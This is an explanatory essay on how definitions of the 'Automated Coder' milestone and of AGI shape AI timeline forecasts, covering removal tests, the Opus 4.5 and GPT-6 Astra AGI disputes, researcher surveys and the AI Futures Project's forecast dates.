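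The AI Futures Project has described the AC in at least three ways. The main text of *AI Futures Model* describes AI that can fully automate the coding at a company building AGI, "replacing the project's entire coding staff". A note to that text says more exactly that the AC, if dropped into the present day, would be "as productive on their own as only human coders with no ...", with 5% of the company's computing supply available to run it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) instead places the milestone at the point when a company building AGI would sooner lay off every human software engineer than give up AI for software engineering.

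| Wording | Comparison it implies | When H = 100, A = 120, B = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole coding staff | A with B, if output must not fall | Not met |
| Match human coders who have no AI | A with H | Met |
| Prefer laying off engineers to giving up AI | A with H, adjusted for costs | Probably met |

All three imply adequacy. "Replacing" the staff is the hardest to interpret. The staff at an AI company already work with AI, so on an ordinary reading their replacement should keep output at B, which would require A to equal B, just short of supremacy. If the company accepted a loss of up to a quarter of its output, the wording would match Cotra's rule applied to coding. "Replacing" amounts to parity only if it means doing what the coders could have done without AI.

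The comparison with coders who have no AI is much clearer, since it is parity almost by definition. Because the AC is "dropped into present day", forecasters compare it with the coders a company has now, and later growth in the company's staff does not make the standard harder to meet. An AI system that could do all the coding but needed half of the company's computing power would not qualify until it could run within the 5% limit.

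The lay-off wording also points to parity, because a company that must lose either its people or its AI will compare A with H. But a real company would also consider money. Suppose AI alone would produce 90 and people alone 100, but the AI costs half as much as the engineers' salaries. The company might prefer to lose the engineers even though AI had not reached parity in output. Conversely, a company might keep its engineers after A had passed H, because they deal with emergencies, know why old code was written as it was and have legal rights to severance pay. The August 2026 update has a version in which a company would rather hire only AIs than hire only people. Nobody needs to be dismissed in that comparison, so severance pay and labour law don't affect it.

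The threshold in the lay-off wording also depends on the size of the company's engineering staff. If a company doubled that staff between 2025 and 2028, its engineers could produce more without AI in 2028, and an AI that would have been preferable to the 2025 staff might not be preferable to the larger one. Someone who made a forecast under one wording and scored it under another could get a different date for the same AI.

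### The dispute over removing the coders

Readers of these definitions have disagreed over what "remove all human coders" means. One asked how likely others thought it was that AI had already met the AC standard, but said the phrase was too ambiguous to answer the question. This reader proposed that it mean removing everyone best described as an individual contributor to the company's engineering. Another pointed out that coders in the comparison project have no AI assistance. The first reader agreed, but said the unclear part was who would be removed from the other project, where AI does the coding.

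That ambiguity could decide the result. A laboratory might have 40 engineers who only write code, 40 researchers who spend half their time writing code and 20 managers. Removing only the engineers leaves the researchers to take over when the AI fails, so the test partly measures how well they can fill in. Removing all 80 people who write code leaves nobody to choose the experiments. A third option is to keep the researchers but forbid them to code. This is closest to what the AC is supposed to measure, but it leaves open whether a researcher may read the AI's code and point out a mistake.

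Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog thought that managers who understood code might soon be able to do without coders, but asked where a company without coders would get such managers. AI might do well for the first year after the coders left, then worse as the people who knew how to direct it also left and nobody replaced them.

A separate objection concerned the lay-off wording, whose weaknesses one of the forecasters has admitted. A reader argued that no company actually has to choose between firing all its engineers and giving up AI, and that imagining the choice would not settle a disagreement, because a company near the threshold would suffer badly either way and probably fall behind its competitors. The lay-off could be anything from a catastrophe, to a serious but manageable setback, to something the company had already done because its engineers weren't worth their pay.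 The reader couldn't tell where on this range the AI Futures Project meant to put the AC.

The reader's range describes how A compares with B. At the catastrophic end, A is close to zero, while the company that has already dismissed its engineers is near or past supremacy. The AC wording compares A with H, so it specifies a point, but that point could lie anywhere on the range. If AI reached parity when the speed-up was 1.2, a lay-off would be a modest setback, but at the speed-up of 20 that Kokotajlo expects, it would be a catastrophe. The reader was therefore right that the wording does not determine how much a lay-off would hurt, although the definition is less vague than they suggested.

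The AI Futures Project's figures imply that AI had not met the standard by August 2026, when Kokotajlo estimated the current coding speed-up at 2, a tenth of what he expects for an AC. Cotra thought AI had probably not reached even adequacy in AI research. She expected that if agents replaced all the people, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She was not certain, since tens of thousands of agents producing a lot of bad code might still advance the field a little over several years.

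Cotra's judgement that AI research would halt doesn't settle the question for coding, because it concerns a company that has lost its researchers as well as its coders. An AC would still have people telling it which experiments to run. Someone could agree with Cotra and still think that AI could match a coding staff that had no AI. The case against is stronger for the broad reading of "replace", since few people claim that a leading company could lose all its coders today and carry on at the same speed.

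### Can a test that nobody runs settle a forecast?

Companies have little reason to run a removal test near most of these thresholds. At adequacy, AI alone produces almost nothing. Cotra doubts that anyone would hand research over to AI that could barely do it, so she expects it to be hard to tell when AI first reaches adequacy. At parity, a company like the one in the earlier example would lose more than half its output by running the test. Supremacy is the exception, because a company that produces more without its people has a reason to remove them, but it comes after the thresholds that most forecasts are about.

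A removal test usually fails the clairvoyance test because it concerns what would have happened, and Howard's clairvoyant has only records of what happens. If no company gives up its coders in 2028, no newspaper will report how much a company's AI would have produced without them. Even a precisely worded forecast can therefore have no recorded answer.

Ordinary events might provide partial evidence. A company can see how much its programmers get done without AI when the service fails for a day, and how much its agents do alone when most of the staff are on holiday. Both are likely to mislead over short periods. Programmers used to AI may be slower on the first day without it than after a month of practice, and agents may work well through a holiday because people left them good instructions. If Cotra is right that agents would take weeks to get completely stuck, a test lasting a few days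 could make them look far more independent than they are.

It isn't obvious how long a proper test should last. Kokotajlo has suggested that an automated coder (AC) would not need to manage the longest projects at the start if it improved fast enough to handle them by the time they came due. Lifland, who requires much longer tasks, said that he did not fully understand this argument. If the argument is correct, an AI that was upgraded during a one-year test could pass it even though a fixed version of the same AI would fail. Forecasters would then have to specify whether the AI may be upgraded during the test and who would upgrade it.

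Another option is to replace the imagined choice with an observable measure. One reader proposed comparing what a company spends on AI with what it spends on engineers' salaries, arguing that a company that spends the same on both must value them equally. In a reply under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a forecaster suggested that revenue might also help, for example if income from AI coding looked likely to overtake the combined income of all software engineers. The forecaster also rated studies of coding speed-up as better evidence than the trend in METR's time horizons.

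Spending is a useful measure because accountants record it, but Cotra's farming example shows why it can't replace a removal test. A farm may well spend more on machinery and fuel than on wages but would still harvest nothing without people. Spending also falls when AI gets cheaper, even if AI is doing more of the work. At most, high spending would show that companies find AI very useful alongside their engineers.

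Evidence from companies with few or no coders would be more direct. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog suggested recording how much coding experience employees had at small companies that have successfully released software. The reader also suggested measuring whether adding non-coders to a company increases how much code it produces, and whether that effect is growing. These measures come closer to A because nobody on the staff could have written the code by hand. They would still be weak evidence about the leading AI companies, where the codebases are much larger and the work is more specialised. The reader also noted that it might be hard to separate code production from revenue.

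Observable events can also be hard to judge. In mid-January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Several months later she decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but when she went back to score it, she found the result more ambiguous, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). A removal test has the same uncertainty about wording, and it also depends on an experiment that no one has run.

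A removal test can still settle a forecast when the result is far from the threshold. If a company dismissed its coders and kept up its pace for a year on the same computing budget, almost everyone would agree that AI had passed parity in coding there. Few would claim parity if several serious attempts to run software projects without coders collapsed within weeks. The evidence may fall between these extremes for years, and AI may cross the threshold during that time without anyone being able to say when.

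## Where programming stands in definitions of AGI

An AI system could replace every programmer without counting as AGI, and under some definitions it could count as AGI while programming badly. Anyone who treats "AI that does most programming" and "AGI" as nearly the same event is relying on a particular definition of AGI, often without saying which.

### What the definitions require

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides this into two requirements, that the system be capable across many kinds of work and that it do that work without a person directing every step. Neither requirement singles out programming. AI that outperformed people at every programming job but nothing else would fall far short of "most"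 economically valuable work, and AI that couldn't program at all might still qualify.

Like "most programming tasks", the Charter's wording leaves open whether to count jobs, hours or wages. It also leaves open whether physical work counts. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks once it was clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean mastery of mental tasks, and later of whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Each change made programming a larger share of the work that counts.

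Other definitions use economic effects instead of abilities. METR's examples are AI that generates $100 billion in profits and AI that raises world economic growth to 10% a year. A very popular coding tool that did nothing else could conceivably meet the first definition.

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the four tasks in the weaker one:

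- Pass a Turing test, a conversation in which the AI tries to convince judges that it is the human.
- Score at least 90% on a multiple-choice test that requires knowledge about the world.
- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the exam pages.
- Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play.

None of these tasks involves programming. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick said that only the Atari game remained, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited the other three to three different models, and the question requires one system to do all four.

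The stronger question does include a coding test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, gives its four conditions:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
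- Average at least 90% on a large test of knowledge in many fields, with at least 75% in each field.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a benchmark of programming exercises, counting only the system's first answer to each.

Interview problems involve programming in the narrow sense, since each comes with a full description of what the program should do. An AI system could pass the test without being able to do most of a programmer's job. An AI that met every other requirement in the question would still fail if it solved only 85% of the problems.

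*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI system that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts psychologists' tests of people to measure ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with a particularly serious weakness in storing long-term memories. Programming is not a separate category because the comparison is with a well-educated adult, and many well-educated adults can't program.

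The AI Futures Project says it has basically abandoned the term "AGI" and uses it only to refer loosely to a set of more precise milestones. Its closest equivalent is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's test is whether the AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. This test covers programming because many programmers can work remotely, but it also covers accounting, customer support and many other jobs.

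*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Because this definition is about learning rather than existing skill, an AI system that programs brilliantly after training on millions of examples gets little credit for doing so. A system that had never seen a program but could learn to write them as quickly as a student would be much closer to AGI.

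### Three invented systems

Few real systems clearly meet some of these definitions and fail others, but hypothetical systems can. Suppose three systems all have the general knowledge and fluent language of a 2026 chatbot, and none can control a robot.

- The *forgetful coder* matches the best engineers on any programming task and works without supervision. It remembers nothing from one task to the next, so it's always like a brilliant employee on the first day of a job.
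- The *office worker* does most desk jobs a little better than the average employee and learns from experience. More than half of the programs it writes don't work.
- The *dependent coder* turns a complete specification into excellent code, but a person has to specify everything. If it gets only a goal, it makes no progress, in programming or anything else.

| Definition | What it requires of programming | Forgetful coder | Office worker | Dependent coder |
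|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Nothing specific | No | Yes, if physical work doesn't count | No |
| Metaculus, weaker question | Nothing | Possibly | Probably | Probably not |
| Metaculus, stronger question | 90% on APPS interview problems | Only if it could also build the model car | No | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No separate score | No | Probably | Unclear |
| AI Futures Project, 95% of remote jobs | Programming jobs count towards the 95% | No | Unclear | No |
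| ARC Prize | Learning it as efficiently as a person | No | Only if it could learn to program as easily as people do | No |

The office worker is the worst programmer of the three but comes closest to being AGI. It fails outright only under the stronger Metaculus question, because of the APPS coding benchmark. Whether it passes the 95% test depends on how many remote jobs it can't do. The test allows failure in one job in twenty, and software jobs could account for much of that.

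The forgetful coder fails most of the definitions because of its memory or its narrowness. Hendrycks and colleagues weight ten abilities equally, so a zero for storing long-term memories limits its total score to 90%, however good it is at everything else. The stronger Metaculus question would be much easier for it to pass. None of the four conditions requires a system to remember earlier work, so the forgetful coder could pass if it were also given the skill to assemble the model car. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a rigid model unable to gain new abilities might still satisfy the question. Traders in that small market put a 76% chance on the market's creator judging the question too weak.

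A similar complaint applies to the weaker question. In *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined giving GPT-5 extra training on SAT mathematics, the multiple-choice test and the Atari game. The result would be a single system that could do all three, but the training would probably make it worse at unrelated tasks. The forgetful coder might also pass this way.

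The dependent coder can't decide what to do next, so it would probably fail both Turing tests, where the judges won't tell it what to say. Its results on the psychological tests are harder to predict. It might score well on many of them because each question fully specifies the task.

The coding system that learns poorly from experience is also the one most likely to qualify as an Automated Coder. It might compensate by writing itself notes in the codebase, as many human programmers do. A forecaster who expects this weakness to persist can therefore predict an Automated Coder soon and AGI much later without contradiction.

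### The argument over Claude Opus 4.5

Around the start of 2026, the AI policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least that it met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra disagreed on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She argued that Opus 4.5 could not do several useful kinds of mental work that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She thought better software around the model would not be enough to fix this, because AI agents were still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. In her view, these weaknesses explained why agents could beat experts on one-off tasks but succeeded less often on long, open-ended projects.

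Cotra's description of Opus 4.5 is close to the forgetful coder. Her vending machine example is good evidence that the model doesn't meet Wikipedia's definition, which she quotes as requiring "virtually all" cognitive tasks. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't meet OpenAI's, since a system can fail at that task and still outperform people at most valuable work. The point about memory is stronger evidence against Ball's claim, because most jobs last for months or years, and an employee who learned nothing in that time would do badly at a large share of them.

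Cotra didn't think the label was worth much argument. She said AI companies had certainly built things that were "pretty general and pretty intelligent", and that the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down". She and Ball may have disagreed more about how much of human work a system has to cover to count as AGI than about what Opus 4.5 could do.

### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

The same disagreement returned on a larger scale after OpenAI presented its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the launch that people might later date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model. Speaking for himself, he added, "I do think we're there". R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that earlier in the year he had said he was 70 to 80% of the way there.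 OpenAI did not make the claim formally in its launch materials.

Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. He had said the same in March, before Astra existed, but using a definition that Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, describes as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. His example was an agent that makes a briefly popular app, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. Coding ability could count for a great deal under this definition, since a good enough programmer with one lucky idea might meet it. Huang's September post didn't mention the $1 billion test. Gil Luria, a technology analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, thought Astra could in theory build such a company but called it a hypothetical until somebody saw one.

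Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, objected that declaring the arrival of AGI without defining it confuses the debate. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he accepted that OpenAI's Astra had made important advances in areas such as programming but saw no evidence that it had the abilities needed for AGI more generally. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier drawn up ten tasks and regarded success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that Marcus estimated Astra might succeed at one or two of them.

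The list is demanding. It includes writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which very few well-educated adults could do. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which uses such an adult as its more modest standard. Forrester analysts criticised him in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* for moving from that definition to the ten tasks, several of which they thought were closer to superintelligence. Their criticism has some merit, although a system that met only one or two of the ten would probably fall short of the easier definition as well.

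#### What ARC Prize claimed

Much of the argument was about one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI system into simple game-like environments without instructions. The system has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the environments. ARC Prize tested Astra with two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what it can remember. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved the model's internal reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

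ARC Prize called Astra a step change in what leading models can do and reported that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But it also wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it had warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It kept to that position because the environments are small and predictable and each has a fixed goal, so they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

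While preparing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize wrote of the gap between people and AI on such tests: "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." This makes closing the gap a necessary condition for AGI, not a sufficient one, so ARC Prize could deny that a system that closed the gap was AGI without moving the goalposts.

The two scores are also relevant to the forgetful coder, because the model was the same in both tests and most of the difference came from how much of its own thinking it could keep. A forecast of an ARC-AGI-3 score therefore needs to specify the harness. A question that required 90% would have resolved as true with one harness and false with the other on the same day.

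#### Verdicts from other definitions

Forrester answered yes, using criteria it had published in August 2025, before anyone there could have seen Astra. It defined AGI as the ability to learn new skills, collaborate with people and machines, and build software tools. Programming is more central to this definition than to any in the table. Astra's strongest result was in tool-building, because it wrote its own code libraries during the ARC games to help solve them. It barely passed on learning, because it lost what it had learned at the end of each run, and Forrester called collaboration "the thin leg".

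Forrester followed good practice by publishing its criteria in advance, but it set a low bar for its first stage of AGI, which only has to be effective "within a specific domain under close supervision". An excellent coding assistant could meet much of that description. Forecasts of AGI based on Forrester's first stage and on OpenAI's Charter would be about almost unrelated events.

The evidence under OpenAI's own definition was mixed. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests automation of multi-step workflows. Live Science reports that Astra fell in the rankings on an independent firm's version of GDPval, OpenAI's set of job tasks, and did worse than its predecessor at customer support and scientific programming in Python. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no GDPval result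 for the model. None of these benchmarks directly measures "most economically valuable work", but they come closer than puzzle games do, and Astra's results on them give little support to the claim that it outperforms people at most of that work.

The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". A few days earlier, he had asked GPT-5.6, the previous OpenAI model, to move his old playlists between music services. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. One anecdote about an older model is weak evidence against Astra, but it illustrates why being "highly autonomous" is a separate requirement from being able to finish the task.

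AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) raises a different difficulty, which is that an ability shown by one of a company's models can't automatically be credited to another. Shortly after the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, and people cited it in the argument over AGI. But a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. The Metaculus questions deal with this by requiring a single unified system, which rules out combining the best results of several.

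The stronger Metaculus question can also resolve on a confident, credible statement from a developer that its system meets the criteria. Brockman's remarks wouldn't qualify because he said that AGI had arrived but didn't say that Astra could build a model Ferrari or pass a two-hour Turing test.

### The case against forecasting AGI

Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that better AI won't settle what counts as AGI, because "intelligence" has several features of an *essentially contested concept*. The philosopher W. B. Gallie used that phrase for certain terms in politics, art and morality. Competent speakers disagree about such a term indefinitely because using it both describes something and judges its worth.

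Aguilera Briones supports this by sorting definitions of AGI by what they measure: performance on tasks, human labour replaced, position on a scale of capability, a profile of mental abilities, or efficiency of learning. He then uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim holds under the definitions based on task performance and fails under those based on capability scales, mental abilities and learning efficiency. The result for replaced labour is indeterminate because there was not enough evidence about jobs. He chose and scored the definitions himself, and says that other people still need to repeat the exercise. In the Astra dispute, though, Forrester and ARC Prize similarly reached different verdicts from the same test results.

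He also worries about who chooses the definition, because AI companies have money at stake in when AGI arrives and can influence the date by writing the definition themselves. Marcus similarly asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further in Scientific American, calling AGI "a very good marketing slogan". She argues that neither people nor machines have general intelligence, because different problems require different abilities that can conflict.

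This is a strong argument against forecasting "AGI" without a definition, but a much weaker one against forecasts with written criteria. Although people have argued for centuries about what democracy is, a forecast that a country will hold an election by June can still come true or fail. Similarly, the stronger Metaculus question can resolve even if half of its forecasters don't consider the system that meets its criteria to be AGI. The risk is that readers will see the headline "AGI" and the date but never learn the criteria, such as the model car task.

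#### Measuring it

One reply is to measure AGI by degrees. With a score such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues, a forecaster can predict when a model will reach 80% or 95% and still see a drop in any one ability. That score weights abilities equally, but other weights are possible. If memory counted for 30% of the total, a model that codes well but has no memory could score at most 70%.

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels instead, from "Emerging" through "Competent" to "Superhuman" AGI, and rated several chatbots of the time as Emerging. Meredith Ringel Morris, who led the work, called the definition practical. It didn't specify which tasks to test or how many a system must do well to count as general, so two people could still place the same system on different levels. Aguilera Briones notes that Competent was the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and that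 DeepMind's researchers thought no public system had reached it.

Halperin prefers to look at real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). If investors expected AI to raise economic growth a lot, real rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth, so growth of 10% would mean real rates of about 10%. Astra's release hardly moved them. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's definition of intelligence, and investors lose money if they're wrong. However, it measures expected growth rather than AI's ability. Real rates have also risen by three or four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes only part of that to spending on AI.

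#### Replacing it with narrower milestones

The other reply is to stop using the term "AGI". The AI Futures Project did this when it adopted the Automated Coder and its later milestones for AI research. Cotra proposed the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that could keep going if every human died. She did so partly because people with very different expectations can seem to agree when they use phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all". A milestone is more useful to forecasters when it exposes such disagreements, and Cotra suspected that many people who think AGI is already here would find her forecast for self-sufficient AI absurd.

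Cotra's milestone depends on use as well as capability. AI that could run power plants wouldn't count if people still ran them, perhaps because the robots to replace them didn't exist. She considers this an advantage because she expects companies to automate quickly once AI can take over. Someone who expects slower adoption would place the milestone well after AI becomes capable of meeting it.

Narrower milestones are still open to dispute, as the three wordings of the Automated Coder show. They also leave out the breadth that made people interested in AGI. An Automated Coder might be useless in a hospital or a law firm. The AI Futures Project's model includes a step from AI research abilities to general ones, which the project describes as "very rough".

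Governments and companies may not be free to drop the term "AGI", because some official AI policies use it. Mitchell points out in Scientific American that different definitions could change how officials apply those policies. A regulator can't use a forecast about automated coding to decide whether such a rule covers Astra.

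## How the forecast date moves with the definition

Forecasters can give dates decades apart for two questions that seem to describe the same event. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. They gave machines an even chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2116.

### Every task and every occupation

The survey came from AI Impacts, a research group that has asked AI researchers similar questions since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues.

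The 2047 date is for "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 2116 date is for "full automation of labor", which exists once machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The first question had 1,714 respondents and the second had 774. Respondents to both were told to leave aside work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

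Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year when the average probability reaches 50%. The forecasts for tasks and occupations were much closer at lower probabilities, with the average reaching 10% by 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

The 69-year gap is puzzling, and the gap was more than 60 years in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what would be left of any occupation. The second date should therefore be about the same as the first or earlier.

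Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about tasks and occupations produced different forecasts. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking first about a job that is very hard to automate may have made them more cautious.

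The survey instructed respondents to ignore adoption in both questions. Sarma and colleagues say full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but deployment can explain the long gap between the two forecast dates only if many respondents disregarded that instruction.

The date also depended on how the survey question was worded, even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents were asked in how many years the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half were asked for the probability at set times, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second.

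A newer round of the survey gives earlier dates, but the puzzling gap between the dates for tasks and occupations remains. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The 50% dates were 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, 56 years apart. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it sampled from. The answers also predate most of the progress in coding agents, so 2042 is a poor guide to what researchers think in late 2026.

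The 2023 survey also asked about individual programming tasks. Respondents gave at least an even chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, about two decades before the date they gave for AI being able to do every task.

### When a definition has several conditions

A definition with several conditions comes true only when the last condition does. Suppose that a definition of AGI requires four abilities, and a forecaster estimates the chance that AI will have each one by 2030:

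| Ability | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Coding | 0.9 |
| Conversation | 0.7 |
| General knowledge | 0.95 |
| Robotics | 0.4 |

If the four capabilities are independent, the chance of having them all is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.4, or about 24%. Raising coding from 0.9 to 1 would increase that only to 27%, while raising robotics from 0.4 to 1 would increase it to 60%. A forecaster using this definition should therefore give much more weight to a good robot than to an excellent coding agent.

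The abilities probably aren't independent, since better training methods could help with all four. In the extreme case, any AI that could handle robotics would also have the other three, and the joint chance would be 40%. That is the maximum, because meeting the whole definition can't be more likely than meeting its hardest part.

The median date for the whole definition can also be later than the median date for every part. If a forecaster's median for each of four independent abilities is 2030, the chance of having all four by then is one in sixteen.

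If the definition instead required only *one* of the four abilities in the table, the chance of meeting it by 2030 would be above 99.9%.

Definitions with more conditions don't always get later forecast dates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks. One question was about an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an Atari game quickly. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, reports a median of 2060 for superforecasters, people with a strong record on shorter-term questions, and 2046 for the experts. At the end of October 2022, the forecast for the stronger Metaculus question, which requires AI to assemble a model car, was 2040. The Metaculus crowd gave an earlier date for what looks like a harder target, so the choice of forecasters evidently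 mattered more than the robotics condition.

The tournament also shows how the same people judged different targets. In a survey after it ended, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour or would bring about an equally profound transformation. They gave only a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by then. The experts gave 25% and 16%. Both groups thought AI could become extremely capable or transform society without causing growth that fast.

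Some forecasters estimate the delay between ability and use separately. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. It also gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing at least half of those jobs within ten years of AGI's arrival. A writer who expects the ability in the 2030s could therefore forecast its use in the workplace for the 2040s.

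### Dates for coding milestones

The AI Futures Project has published forecast dates for several milestones, so readers can see how far apart the same forecasters place them, although it is easy to compare the wrong dates.

When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, its model gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for the superhuman coder (SC), the AI described earlier that programs very fast and runs in many copies. Eli Lifland's personal median was 2030, because he expected the model to contain mistakes. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model that put the SC in 2032. The group attributed most of the change to a better treatment of how AI speeds up AI research.

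By then it was mainly forecasting the Automated Coder (AC), a less demanding milestone. Lifland's median for the AC was mid-2032, two and a half years later than his earlier date of 2030. Because the 2030 date was for the harder milestone, his expectations for coding had slipped by more than two and a half years.

In April 2026 both leading forecasters moved their AC medians earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gave four reasons for the change:

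- It switched to a newer version of METR's time-horizon measurements.
- It added data from newly tested models.
- The forecasters shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon currently takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an AC would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

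A simplified calculation shows roughly how much the last two changes matter. Suppose the best model starts with a time horizon of one hour and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching a three-year horizon, or 6,000 hours, takes log₂(6,000) ≈ 12.6 doublings, compared with about 11 for a one-year horizon.

| Requirement | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 69 months | 50 months |
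| One year | 60 months | 44 months |

Cutting the requirement alone brings the date forward by about nine months, and shortening the doubling time alone brings it forward by 19. These figures can't show how much each change contributed to Kokotajlo's actual shift of about 18 months, because the one-hour start is invented and the real model lets the doublings get faster. They do suggest that the cut contributed less than the faster trend. Lifland's date also moved by a similar amount, and the list of reasons includes no such cut for him.

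Kokotajlo changed his estimate of the time horizon that corresponds to the AC, not the definition of the AC. But for someone forecasting when METR will measure a one-year horizon, the choice between one year and three is part of the definition of the target.

By August the forecasters had less confidence in this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does. They added methods based on revenue and on coding speed-up. The simplest version of the speed-up method assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates a present speed-up of 2, a speed-up of 20 for an AC and a doubling time of five months. With these estimates, an AC arrives after 5 × log₂(19/1), or about 21 months, in May 2028.

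The date is not very sensitive to the threshold, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. Uncertainty about today's speed-up matters more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly its lowest plausible value, and starting from there would delay the AC until spring 2030.

After weighing all their methods, the three forecasters gave these dates for the AC:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
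|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### From the Automated Coder to later milestones

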